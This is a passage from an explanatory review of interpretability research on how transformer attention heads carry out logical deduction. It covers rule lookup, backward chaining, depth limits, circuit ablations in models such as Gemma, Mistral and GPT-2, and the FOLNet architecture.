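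The swaps are strong evidence for the claimed mechanism because they test what each head contributes to the answer. They would have failed if the answer had depended on some other feature of the tree that the heads passed on.

### When the path is longer than the model is deep

The first layer only prepares the search, so six layers allow five steps up the tree. For longer paths, the model combines two other methods.

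The model also climbs the tree from other starting nodes, at positions it doesn't need for anything else, such as commas or tokens whose content it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Suppose the last position has climbed from G to C to B, and a register token has climbed from B to E to A. Copying the second path to the last position takes the search from B to A in one step. When the researchers replaced the contents of the register tokens after layer 4 with those from another tree, predictions didn't change for paths of up to four edges, hardly changed for five, and changed a lot for longer paths.

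The other method is a guess. In the last two layers, the heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the score of the node where it starts and lowers the score of the node where it ends. For most nodes inside the tree, the two effects roughly cancel, but the scores of end points only go down. The scores of the current node's children are not lowered, and they go up if those children have children of their own. The model is therefore more likely to choose a child that isn't a dead end.

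This makes sense when the goal is far away, but it can't help when both children lead further. It still works fairly often on long paths because random trees with long paths have fewer forks.

The same two heads act as deduction heads on shorter paths. When Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the heads' outputs on long paths, as though the heads were still climbing the tree, the model gave wrong answers with high confidence. So "deduction head" describes what a head does on some inputs, and a researcher who tested only short paths would have missed the guessing.

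The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the end points up to the root, though a preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms. The model also had separate tokens for a node at the start and at the end of an edge, which ordinary text doesn't provide. Brinkmann and colleagues say their results don't show a general ability to reason.

### More steps than layers

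In Chen's account, each layer performs one round of deduction, and the tree model mostly works the same way. A transformer can get through more steps in the same number of layers by combining rules before it applies them. From "if A then B" and "if B then C" it can derive "if A then C", and from two such combined rules it can derive one that spans four steps.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied this with a task called k-hop, a chain of $k$ lookups like those that Altabaa and colleagues tested. Each hop goes from a symbol to the symbol that followed its previous occurrence. In the string "baebcabebdea", the "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop from the final "a" gives "b". The previous occurrence of that "b" is followed by "c", so two hops give "c".

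They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each are enough for $k$ hops. Once every position has found the target of its own first hop, the next layer lets it look up its target's target, which is two hops away. The layer after that covers four hops, and so on. Assuming a widely used conjecture about parallel computing, they also proved that the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of $k$ unless the model is very wide.

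Trained models followed the same pattern. On strings of 100 symbols, four-layer models performed well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate results of the proof's construction, although this is weaker evidence of how the models compute than swapping the outputs of heads.

Sanford and colleagues also proved that a recurrent network with fewer than $k$ layers can't solve this task unless it becomes very wide as the text grows. Attention has this advantage because it lets all pairs of tokens interact at once, which would be just as useful if the symbols had no logical meaning.

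Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, asked how far this can go when the facts come in any order. Their prompts consist of pairs of numbers, such as 59→67 and 67→74, followed by a starting number. The model has to give the number that it reaches after a fixed number of steps. Tian and colleagues assume that a token can collect everything held by any earlier token with which it shares a number. Under this assumption, the largest number of steps $S$ for a model with $L$ layers satisfies

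$$2^{L-1}-1 \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

The lower limit comes from doubling. The first layer only joins the two numbers of each pair. In the second layer, the token with the starting number gains one step, while the pairs join into pieces of two steps. The token then gains two more steps in the third layer and four in the fourth. The upper limit requires the pairs to appear in a favourable order. A pair that comes later in the text than both of its neighbours in the chain can collect both at once, which makes a piece of three steps instead of two. The gains are then one, three, nine and so on.

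| Layers | One step per layer | Doubling | Best possible order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |

Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models and tested them on pairs that never appeared in training. A sufficiently wide model was right 99.6% of the time on three steps, but accuracy fell to 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five.

The four-step result is the most informative because the theory predicts which prompts the model should get right. A four-step chain fits into three layers only if its third fact comes after both the second and the fourth. The model scored about 90% on prompts with this order and about 20% on the rest. In a random order, the third fact comes last of these three a third of the time, so overall accuracy would be about 43%. That is close to the 46.1% and not far from the 35–40% in the training curves.

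Tian and colleagues also switched off attention links one at a time to see which the answer depended on. When the facts were in a favourable order, the essential links formed exactly the route the theory predicts, but no clear route remained when they rearranged the same facts unfavourably.

Doubling required a much wider model. A three-layer model with vectors of 128 numbers scored 11.9% on three-step problems, while one with vectors of 256 numbers scored 72.2%. A four-layer model could take one step per layer and quickly learned the task with 128. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues also had vectors of 128 numbers, which may be why it climbed one step at a time even though doubling could in principle have taken it up 31 edges. Doubling doesn't always need a wider model, though, since the construction for k-hop works with vectors of a fixed size. Tian and colleagues built a transformer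 by hand to reach their limit, in which attention gathers the matching pieces and feed-forward layers merge them into an ordered chain.

### A proof that gradient descent finds the lookup

Brinkmann and colleagues found backward chaining in a trained model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that training produces backward chaining in a simplified version of the tree task. Their transformer has one layer and no feed-forward network. It writes the path one node at a time, starting from the goal, so each pass only has to perform one step.

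If the model has reached node $x$, the attention score of an edge with child $y_j$ is

$$y_j^{\top} B\, x$$

where $B$ is the matrix that training adjusts. It starts at zero, so at first all edges get equal weight. During training, the score of a node with itself keeps growing, while the scores between different nodes stay small. The head therefore learns to attend to the edge whose child is $x$, and it outputs that edge, which contains the parent. In a tree with 31 nodes, a score of 4 for the right edge and 0 for everything else gives that edge 64% of the weight. A score of 10 gives it 99.9%.

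Here the model learns to recognise when two nodes are the same. This is enough for it to apply any rule in the prompt, including rules that did not appear in its training data.

Yang and colleagues also proved a result for writing the path from the root to the goal. Their model first writes the path backward, from the goal to the root, and then reverses it. One head finds the next node, and a second tracks the direction and switches it at the root. The model writes about twice as many steps, but it needs only one layer, while Brinkmann and colleagues' model needed six.

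The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- Each edge arrives as a single token with parent and child in separate parts of the vector, so the model doesn't need to learn the copying that the first layer of the tree model performs.
- The vectors for different nodes are all at right angles to each other.
- The value and output matrices are fixed in advance, and so are large parts of the query and key matrices.
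- Training minimises the average error over all perfect binary trees of one depth, in which every branch is equally long, and it shows the model the correct earlier steps.

Under these assumptions, the trained model also solves unseen trees of other shapes and depths, as long as their nodes come from the same set. Yang and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on 1,024 random trees. The proof makes it less surprising that training finds such heads, but much of the circuit was in place before training.

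Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write out at least $k$ steps to make $k$ hops, unless it is very wide.

### Rules with several premises

The rules in all these tasks have one premise. Vompa and Tammet used rules with up to three, which makes their problems closer to the logic Chen had in mind. They made three changes to stop their models from learning shortcuts. They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, so that counting facts or rules no longer helps much. They let all tokens of a problem attend to each other, because a rule may depend on something that comes later in the text. They also trained each model both to answer directly and to write out a forward-chaining proof.

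The written proofs helped most, raising the accuracy of direct answers on Label-Priority problems by 19 percentage points on average, even though the model has no proof to draw on when it answers directly. Without the proofs, adding layers did not improve accuracy. A model with 8 layers scored 65.6% and one with 32 scored 61.6%.

With all three changes, depth made a large difference. The table gives accuracy on Label-Priority problems for models trained only on Rule-Priority problems that needed at most six rounds of forward chaining.

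| Layers | Up to 6 rounds, direct | Up to 6 rounds, written proof | 7 to 12 rounds, direct | 7 to 12 rounds, written proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 48 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

It took 48 layers for direct answers to stay within one percentage point of written proofs for every number of rounds, although eight layers should be enough for six rounds if each layer performs one. Vompa and Tammet say they can't fully explain this gap. Most of the improvement came between 8 and 16 layers, and 16 layers were enough to meet the same standard on problems from the training generator. The extra layers therefore seem to make the model more reliable on unfamiliar problems rather than let it perform more rounds.

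The models may also use more than one method. Vompa and Tammet read off the eight-layer model's provisional answer after each layer. When all rules had one premise, the answer settled after about $\log_2 \delta$ layers for a proof of $\delta$ rounds, which suggests that the model combines rules. With three premises per rule, it settled only after $\delta$ layers or more, as in forward chaining. This makes sense, because combining rules with several premises produces longer, more unwieldy rules. For example, "if A and B then C" and "if C and D then E" combine into "if A and B and D then E", which has three premises, and the next combination can have even more.

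Much larger models don't pick up this ability from ordinary training. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters. Without writing out steps, the models did no better than chance on Label-Priority problems that needed two or more rounds. Qwen 3 stayed above 90% when it could write out its reasoning.

### What decides between rules and shortcuts

The four-layer models of Altabaa and colleagues couldn't learn whether a path exists between two of eight nodes, while Brinkmann and colleagues' model found paths in trees of 16 nodes. Trees are easier, and Brinkmann's model had more layers, but the training targets also differed. A model that must write the whole path gets easy examples from every tree, since the last steps need little or no search. Sanford and colleagues likewise mixed tasks that needed many hops with tasks that needed few. By contrast, training on a single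 yes-or-no answer doesn't reward correct intermediate steps, and the model can lower its error sooner by using any count that correlates with the answer.

Vompa and Tammet's comparison is the cleanest evidence for this because they changed only the training targets, not the problems. Their result agrees with what Altabaa and colleagues saw when they gave feedback on every arrow instead of only on the final answer.

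A model that learns the rules can still use shortcuts. The tree model guesses when the path is too long for it. Vompa and Tammet also trained a model that applies the same layer eight times. Forward chaining needs at least six passes for a six-round proof. On proofs of that length, the model's answers settled after six or more passes for Label-Priority problems, but after fewer than six for Rule-Priority problems, the kind it was trained on. High accuracy on familiar problems can therefore hide shortcuts, even in a model that can chain rules.

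### Lookup, pointer or "and"

In at least one trained model, the tree model, self-attention acts as a logic operator for rules with one premise. It finds the rule whose conclusion is the goal and replaces the goal with that rule's premise, which is a complete step of backward chaining.

Describing the heads as following pointers is equally accurate. The same heads could trace a call through a list of phone extensions that forward to one another. They also put nearly all their weight on one position. The logical readings of attention are hardest to tell apart in that case, so this model can't show whether the weighted sum is better read as "and", "or" or a lookup.

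Only Vompa and Tammet's task requires "and". The models in their table on depth have no feed-forward layers, yet the deepest one scored 100.0% on Label-Priority problems of up to six rounds. Attention and the normalisation steps between layers must therefore compute the "and" together.

There are at least two ways to do this. A head could attend to whichever premise is least likely to be true, as in the example of Ana's parents. Or it could average the premises, and later layers could check whether the average is as high as it can be. Vompa and Tammet's probes show that, as models get deeper, it becomes easier to read from each token whether its statement is provable. This fits forward chaining but doesn't distinguish between the two methods. Vompa and Tammet did not intervene on individual heads.

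Adding feed-forward layers to ordinary eight-layer models made no consistent difference, so attention can handle rules with several premises on its own if it has enough separate layers. But in the model that reuses a single layer, adding them raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 85.9% to 95.9%.

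## What do attention heads do when large language models deduce?

Attention heads mostly find the rule and facts that a question depends on and copy them to the position where the model writes its next word. Researchers have traced this work to small groups of heads, and switching off about 3% of a model's heads can leave it unable to write a correct proof. In the most detailed study, the heads also choose between premises according to which ones are true, which is part of what "and" and "or" require. Researchers know less about where a model applies the rule, because in most of these tasks it can copy the conclusion from the prompt.

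### Two rules, three facts and a question

*A Implies B*, by Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues at Purdue University and Google Research, studies Mistral-7B and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each problem has five variables. For example, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", A and D are true, and B is false. The model must give the truth value of C.

The prompt starts with a few worked examples, so the models answer with a short proof, such as "A is true; if A or B is true, then C is true; so C is true." If the premises don't establish the conclusion, the right answer is "undetermined" rather than "false".

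Gemma-2-27B solved 86% of the problems. The two smaller models had more trouble with "and", so Hong and colleagues studied them only on "or". Gemma-2-9B scored about 83% on those problems and Mistral about 70%. Mistral scored 96% on questions about the one-premise rule, so most of its errors were on the two-premise rule.

The analysis concerns the first word of the proof, the "A" in "A is true". Before writing it, a model has to find the rule whose conclusion is C, the facts relevant to that rule, and the fact that determines the answer. Whenever a model got an "or" problem wrong, its first word was already wrong.

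To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues paired each problem with a copy whose question is about E instead of C, so that the proof should start with D instead of A. They replaced one head's output on the original with its output on the copy, and measured how far this moved the model from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified 13 important heads in four families. The table describes one head from each family. The percentages are shares of the head's attention within the problem, excluding the worked examples.

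| Family | Attends from | Attends to | Score without the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule-locating | the variable in the question | the conclusion of the rule for that variable (over 85%) | −0.97 |
| rule-moving | the colon before the answer | the variable in the question (about 50%) | −0.40 |
| fact-processing | the colon before the answer | the fact that settles the answer (about 60%) | 0.17 |
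| decision | the colon before the answer | the variable that should begin the proof (about 80%) | −1.11 |

The last column comes from a test of whether these 13 heads are enough. Hong and colleagues ran the original problem but froze all other heads to their outputs on the copy. A score of 1 means the model prefers A to D as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means it prefers D just as strongly. With only these 13 heads running normally, the score was 0.94. Freezing any one family as well removed most of the preference for A or reversed it. Mistral has four similar families, which scored 0.98.

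The researchers also tested what each family of heads does by replacing only its queries, keys or values. In one test, they swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and gave the heads the keys from the reordered prompt. A head that finds a rule by its content should then attend to the wrong place. The largest effects came from the rule-locating heads. For the rule-moving heads, only the values mattered, because these heads attend to the variable in the question, whichever variable it is.

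### Backward from the question

The rule-locating heads work much like the lookup that Phan and Yamamoto built by hand, which finds the rule whose conclusion is the goal. In "A or B implies C", C comes last, so its vector can already contain information about A and B, and a head that attends to C can retrieve these premises. This is a step of backward chaining, as in the small model that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on trees.

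Chen's account describes forward chaining. The models could have done this by applying the rules while processing them, since the rules and facts come before the question. Instead, most of the circuit becomes active only after the question. Hong and colleagues call this lazy reasoning.

When the model then writes the rule into its proof, it reuses the rule-locating and decision heads, so the circuit is not a fixed sequence that runs once per problem.

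### Choosing the premise that settles the rule

The head in the example of Ana's parents computed "and" by attending to whichever premise was less likely to be true. The first word of these proofs depends on a similar choice between premises. If one premise of "A or B implies C" is true and the other false, the proof has to cite the true one. For "A and B implies C", it has to cite the false one, because one false premise is enough to leave C undetermined.

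Hong and colleagues swapped the truth values of A and B and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In Mistral, they then replaced the keys of one group of heads with those from the changed prompt. This moved the model about a third of the way to the new answer, far more than replacing the keys of any other group did. The group includes two of the fact-processing heads. Keys affect where a head attends, so where these heads attend depends on which premise is true.

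This is evidence for a logical operation inside attention, and it conflicts with Chen's assumption that the choice of premises doesn't depend on their truth. But the heads' behaviour only loosely matches "or". Mistral's fact-processing heads usually gave less attention to false facts, yet they favoured the right fact in only some of the problems. A head that simply attends more to true facts would also pass the test with "or". It would fail with "and", but the researchers didn't test "and" in the two smaller models.

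Gemma-2-27B had to handle rules with "and" as well as rules with "or", and it has additional heads that attend to that word in the relevant rule. Hong and colleagues changed only this word, in problems with one true and one false premise, and found that these heads strongly affect which premise the model cites. The word therefore seems to determine whether the model selects a true premise or a false one. They analysed this model less thoroughly because they had limited computing power. Its circuit is also less sequential, because some of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads.

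The clearest case of "and" and "or" comes from much smaller models, which Hong and colleagues trained only on a longer version of the task. These models have no feed-forward layers, and three layers with three heads each were enough for 100% accuracy. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the first word of the proof from the vector at the answer position after two layers. For "and" problems, the probe always predicted a variable that the prompt stated was false, and for "or" problems, one that it stated was true, though not always one that the question depended on. Heads in the third layer identify the two variables at the start of the relevant chain of rules, and the model then picks the right one.

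Hong and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this partial answer by replacing the vector after two layers with one from a version of the same problem that had the opposite operator. Accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. Attention and normalisation together can therefore learn to select a premise according to the operator. Large models don't necessarily do this in the same way. In the small models, the same components process facts and prepare the answer, while Mistral and Gemma use separate heads for these steps.

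### What about the feed-forward layers?

Hong and colleagues also replaced the outputs of Gemma-2-9B's feed-forward layers. On a scale where 1 means the model switches completely to the other answer, most of these layers scored below 0.1. The exception was the first feed-forward layer, which earlier research treats as an extension of the token's initial vector. Hong and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers play a limited role.

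That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the test of the 13 heads, every feed-forward layer ran normally, so the score of 0.94 shows what the heads can do together with all the feed-forward layers. Replacing one layer at a time can also miss a computation that several layers share.

Hong and colleagues justify leaving the feed-forward layers free on the grounds that these layers don't move information between tokens, so they can count as part of the path from one head to the next. This is reasonable for tracing where information goes but a problem for finding where deduction happens, because a head might only fetch the premises for a feed-forward layer to combine.

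*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct stages of computation and specialised heads in four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families on one- or two-step problems. It also finds that the models collect information at tokens that mark boundaries in the text. But it has the same gap, as it acknowledges that the computations inside the feed-forward layers remain largely unknown.

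### Removing heads while the model writes a proof

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the heads that matter when a model writes out its reasoning. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, on problems with between 8 and 18 rules and facts. Worked examples showed the models a compact proof notation in which each line lists the facts used, then the rule, then the conclusion.

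They first checked how much probability the models gave to each correct token. Most of the tokens with a probability below 80% involved one of three choices:

- which premise to use
- whether to add another premise
- which rule to apply

The models were usually confident about the conclusion. This isn't surprising, because if a line already names Rule 4 ("if A then D"), the model only has to copy D.

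Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the heads behind the three choices. They changed a fact or a rule in the prompt so that the model should choose differently, then restored the original output of one head at a time. In Llama, a single head recovered more than 30 percentage points of the probability of the right rule. In the Qwen models, the best head recovered more than 12. The heads that retrieve facts and rules were in earlier layers than the heads that choose between them. Many heads had several roles, and these were mainly retrieval heads in Llama and choosing heads in the Qwen models.

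The researchers selected the most important retrieval heads and decision heads for each of the three choices, about 3% of all heads in total, and set their outputs to zero. The share of correct proof steps fell almost to zero in all four models. Removing a random 3% of heads did much less damage, less even than removing only the heads for one choice, about 1% of the total.

The test was repeated on two standard benchmarks of deduction, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Without the selected heads, Phi-4 scored 44.6% on ProntoQA, where each question has two possible answers, and 29.2% on ProofWriter, where each has three. Both scores are close to chance. The models still produced proofs in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense.

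These heads are clearly important for written deduction, but they aren't specific to it. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues used MMLU, a large set of exam questions on general knowledge. Removing the heads for one choice had about the same effect as removing random heads, but removing all of these heads lowered accuracy substantially more than random removal did. Nguyen and colleagues call the decline slight in their introduction, but when discussing the results they conclude that the models also use these heads for broad knowledge tasks.

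MMLU is also a weak control here, because its questions rarely require a model to search the prompt repeatedly for matching items. A better control would be a lookup task without logic, such as tracing forwarded phone calls. If accuracy collapsed on that task too, the heads would be general lookup heads. ProntoQA and ProofWriter can't show whether they are, because the models wrote their proofs for both in the same notation.

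Nguyen and colleagues left out feed-forward layers from the start, which they list among their limitations. They argued that attention routes information while feed-forward layers mainly store facts, and they cited the small effects in *A Implies B* as support. These two main studies in the area therefore don't provide independent evidence that feed-forward layers are unimportant, because *A Implies B* left the layers running and Nguyen and colleagues relied partly on its results.

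Earlier in the year, the same researchers had shown that better lookup of rules can improve deduction. In their notation, a label such as "Rule14" can be far from the text of the rule it names. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) adjusted selected heads so that each label attended more to the text of its own rule and less to other rules. This improved performance on ProofWriter, ProntoQA and two other logic benchmarks, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models needed no further training, so at least some of their mistakes came from failing to retrieve the right rule.

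### A syllogism solved by suppressing the wrong answer

A model can also reach a valid conclusion without appearing to apply a rule. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, an older model with 345 million parameters. They had it complete syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the correct answer is C.

The prompt already contains "A are B", so the simplest continuation is to repeat B, and some heads make the model more likely to do so. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in layer 11 then attends from the position of C to the second B and lowers the score of B. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where C now scores higher than B.

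Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and contrast it with the way human experts apply rules of inference. The head in layer 11 also doesn't concentrate its weight on one token. It puts an average weight of only 0.15 on the second B, though no other position gets more.

The circuit was tested on 15 valid forms of syllogism. In four of them, GPT-2 Medium preferred the right term to the middle term at least 60% of the time, and the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for all four. The model did badly on most forms that involve negation. Since all 15 forms are valid, the results don't show what the circuit would do with an invalid one, such as "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". Suppressing the repeated letter would favour C here too, but "all A are C" doesn't follow from the premises.

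The mechanism was less reliable with real words than with letters. The circuit alone could not restore the model's performance on syllogisms with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." In another test, the researchers replaced the subject ("pilots" in this example), which should not affect what term completes the conclusion. The average preference for the right term hardly changed with letters but fell by 0.66 logits with words, though the effect varied a lot between examples. Kim and colleagues attribute this to other heads that carry general knowledge.

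Larger Pythia models and Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar mechanism. Qwen2.5 also suppresses the repeated term, but at the end of the prompt instead of at the position of C. The two smallest Pythia models showed no stable mechanism. A circuit found in one model is therefore only a guide to what other models might do.

### Heads that track variables

To apply a general rule, a model has to track which object plays which role, whatever the object is. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the model two examples of a pattern made of random words, such as "cup sky cup" and "tin oak tin", and had it complete a third, such as "fig map". The pattern was either ABA, as here, or ABB, and the model completed it correctly 95% of the time. The task requires variables, but it is not deduction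 from stated premises, because the model has to infer the rule from examples.

Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, attend from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They mainly pass on that word's position in the example, and much less its identity. Symbolic induction heads use these positions to predict whether the A or the B should come next. Retrieval heads then find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example.

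The symbol abstraction heads are the best match in a large model for the join of Zhang and colleagues. In logical notation, such a head could compute

$$\exists y\; \text{Same}(x,y) \wedge \text{First}(y)$$

The statement "some earlier word is the same as this one and comes first" is true of the third word in an ABA example and false in an ABB example. The head's attention score would compute "same", and its value would provide "first". Only one earlier word matches the third in each example, so the head doesn't have to distinguish "some" from an average.

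Yang and colleagues separated roles from words by comparing prompts in which the same word ends an example but plays different roles, as in "cup sky cup" and "sky cup cup". Copying the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern. They also removed heads, starting with the most important, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed the least important heads from the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all the heads in the model were gone.

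The separation isn't complete, since outputs of the first two groups still contain some information about the specific words. Yang and colleagues describe the model as only approximating symbolic computation. They suggest this may be why the content of an argument affects how well language models reason, which would fit what Kim and colleagues saw with syllogisms.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the same three stages in three model families. The circuit already works when a model has seen too few examples to be accurate. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised one-example accuracy from 17% to 88%.

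A follow-up suggests that such mechanisms don't depend on attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. The transformers stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the last token's vector, then rotated the vector depending on the rule to move the right word into the part that determines the output.

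Li and Webb then swapped the internal representations of the two roles and counted how often the answer changed to match the other rule. The answer never changed this way with a vocabulary of 50 words, and nearly always did with 500 or more. Networks made only of fully connected layers, with no attention, behaved in much the same way when their training data were varied enough. A symbolic mechanism in a transformer's heads is therefore evidence of how that transformer works, but it is not evidence that the transformer needed attention to learn the task.

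### Where does the model apply the rule?

Heads that put most of their weight on one token are common in these studies, especially among the rule-locating and decision heads. These heads select a rule or a premise and move it, and the logical readings of attention are largely the same for them. The step from the premises to the conclusion is harder to find.

The experiments mostly either stop before the model draws a conclusion or make that step trivial. In *A Implies B*, the circuit selects the premise that begins the proof, and the model writes the truth value of C only later, when the premise and the rule are already in its output. In the proofs of Nguyen and colleagues, the model can copy the conclusion from the rule it has just named. In the syllogisms, the answer is the term that remains after suppression.

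On Chen's account, a head should compute the truth of the conclusion, C, from the truth of the premises. To test this, researchers would have to find a representation of "C is true" in the model before it writes anything, then check whether that representation first appears in the output of a head or of a feed-forward layer. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they lack such an analysis, since they mostly studied where heads attend and not what the vectors contain.

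Rule lookup and variable binding are the logical readings that best fit the results. The fact-processing heads do slightly more than this, because their attention depends on truth values. But that dependence comes through their attention scores, as in a soft minimum or maximum, rather than through the sum of logits in Chen's derivation.

Another limitation is that the prompts are highly regular. Hong and colleagues point out that the problems in existing benchmarks vary too much in wording and content for activation patching. They chose their own problems as components of larger reasoning problems. It is still unknown whether the same heads perform the same functions in a legal argument or a mathematical proof.

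### Models trained to reason at length

Most of these circuits come from models that are now old, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their task is simple compared with what "thinking" models can do. Studies of newer models suggest that writing out the reasoning can change which heads are necessary. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) examines abstract reasoning in Gemma 4, a model that processes images and text. Switching off the three heads most important for recognising relations reduced the 26-billion-parameter version's accuracy to chance when it answered directly. With those heads still off, it scored 100% when it could reason in writing first.

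This doesn't contradict the collapse that Nguyen and colleagues observed, since they chose heads for their role in written reasoning and removed many more of them. But a head that a model needs to answer directly may be unnecessary when the model can write out its reasoning.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares circuits across model families and finds that training for reasoning also produces new specialised heads. When models learn from written examples of reasoning, these heads accumulate and remain. With a common form of reinforcement learning, fewer heads become active, and they come and go as the reward changes. Models with a switch for explicit reasoning have no separate set of "thinking" heads. Turning explicit reasoning off activates a larger but less efficient set of other heads.

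*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studies smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. While such a model writes its final answer to a maths problem, some heads attend to its earlier reasoning, and their attention moves forward through that reasoning roughly in step with the answer. Part of this attention may only reflect the length of the reasoning, as the paper notes. If the pattern holds, these heads retrieve conclusions the model has already written, and the inferences happened earlier, over many passes through the network.

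## What happens to reasoning when attention is extended, frozen or replaced?

Transformers lose much of their ability to find and chain items in a prompt when their attention weights no longer depend on the text. They keep most of it when the query and key matrices stay at their random initial values, or when layers that need less computation replace most of the attention layers. Building more logic into a transformer has improved some models and made no difference to others.

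Experiments that extend, freeze or replace attention can test whether its logical character explains why transformers reason well. They test this more directly than a derivation can, because a derivation relies on attention's formula, which would be the same if transformers reasoned badly. But it is hard to change only attention's logical character, since most changes also affect how much a network can store, how much it computes or how easily it trains.

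### FOLNet keeps a record of relations

In an ordinary transformer, a head scores each pair of tokens, uses the scores once and discards them. FOLNet keeps a vector for each token and another for each pair of tokens, and each layer can read and update both.

Chen pretrained FOLNet on the same 16 GB of text and the same training tasks as BERT, and retrained BERT in the same way for comparison. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and scores on RTE, the GLUE task of judging whether one text follows from another. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

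| Model | Parameters | GLUE average | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, retrained | 110 million | 82.7 | 66.8 |
| FOLNet with only the two attention operators | 110 million | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| new position encoding | 109 million | 84.7 | 72.9 |
| 64 numbers per pair of tokens instead of 12 | 110 million | 85.1 | 74.7 |
| trans operator | 110 million | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| prod operator | 117 million | 86.7 | 81.6 |
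| mu operator | 124 million | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| cjoin operator | 138 million | 87.7 | 83.5 |

BERT already has both attention operators, so in the first step, from 82.7 to 84.0, FOLNet adds only the record of relations. The gain falls to 0.9 points if we compare FOLNet with the published BERT, which scored 83.1.

The trans operator, which chains two relations, gives the largest gain of any single operator and adds almost no parameters. When Chen added it, accuracy on RTE, which tests inference, rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy on film-review sentiment barely changed (93.2 and 93.1). We would expect this pattern if trans helps specifically with inference. However, RTE has the smallest training set of the GLUE tasks, so its scores are less reliable.

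The extra operators also need room to store their results. Adding all four raised the average from 84.7 to 85.6 with 12 numbers per pair, and from 85.1 to 87.7 with 64.

FOLNet's extra memory for pairs of tokens is a problem for the comparison with BERT. A text of 128 tokens has 16,384 pairs, so with 64 numbers per pair, FOLNet holds about a million numbers for pairs and only about 98,000 for tokens. Two models can therefore have the same number of parameters but very different amounts of working memory. A fair test of whether the logical design helps would need a third network with the same extra memory and computation but without that design. It's not obvious what that network would look like, since FOLNet's operators are also just the available ways of multiplying arrays indexed by tokens and pairs.

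*Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) recounts an independent argument for storing relations. To learn "grandmother", a model has to combine the link from Ana to her mother with the link from her mother to Clara. Standard attention has nowhere to store the result as a relation between Ana and Clara. The earlier Edge Transformer keeps a vector for each pair of tokens and updates it by going through every possible third token, much as trans does. An ordinary transformer can write "grandmother: Clara" into Ana's vector instead, but then that one vector has to hold all of Ana's relations.

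If FOLNet's gains come from logic, they suggest that ordinary attention lacks something useful for deduction. This neither refutes nor supports Chen's explanation of why transformers reason well.

### FOLNet on logic problems

FOLIO is a more direct test. It gives a model premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. In one problem, there are six kinds of wild turkey. Tom is a wild turkey but isn't any of the first five kinds, so he must be the sixth.

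The large FOLNet scored 70.6%, and RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, scored 67.7%. (Chen's text gives the advantage as 3.9 points, but the scores differ by 2.9.) The large FOLNet also had more parameters, 437 million compared with 356 million. The smaller FOLNet scored 64.2% after training on 16 GB of text, compared with 57.8% for the smaller BERT. After training on 160 GB, it still scored 64.2%, just below the smaller RoBERTa's 64.7%.

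All these scores come from the same 204 problems. The large model's advantage is about six problems, and RoBERTa's advantage over the smaller model is one problem. Each score has a standard error of about three percentage points, so none of these gaps is convincing on its own.

The gaps are much larger on CLUTRR, where a model reads a short story about a family and has to infer how two members are related. Chen trained FOLNet on stories that needed up to three or four steps and tested it on stories that needed up to ten. It beat BERT by 54 to 81 points on stories with as many steps as those in the training data, and by 8 to 41 points on stories with numbers of steps it had not been trained on.

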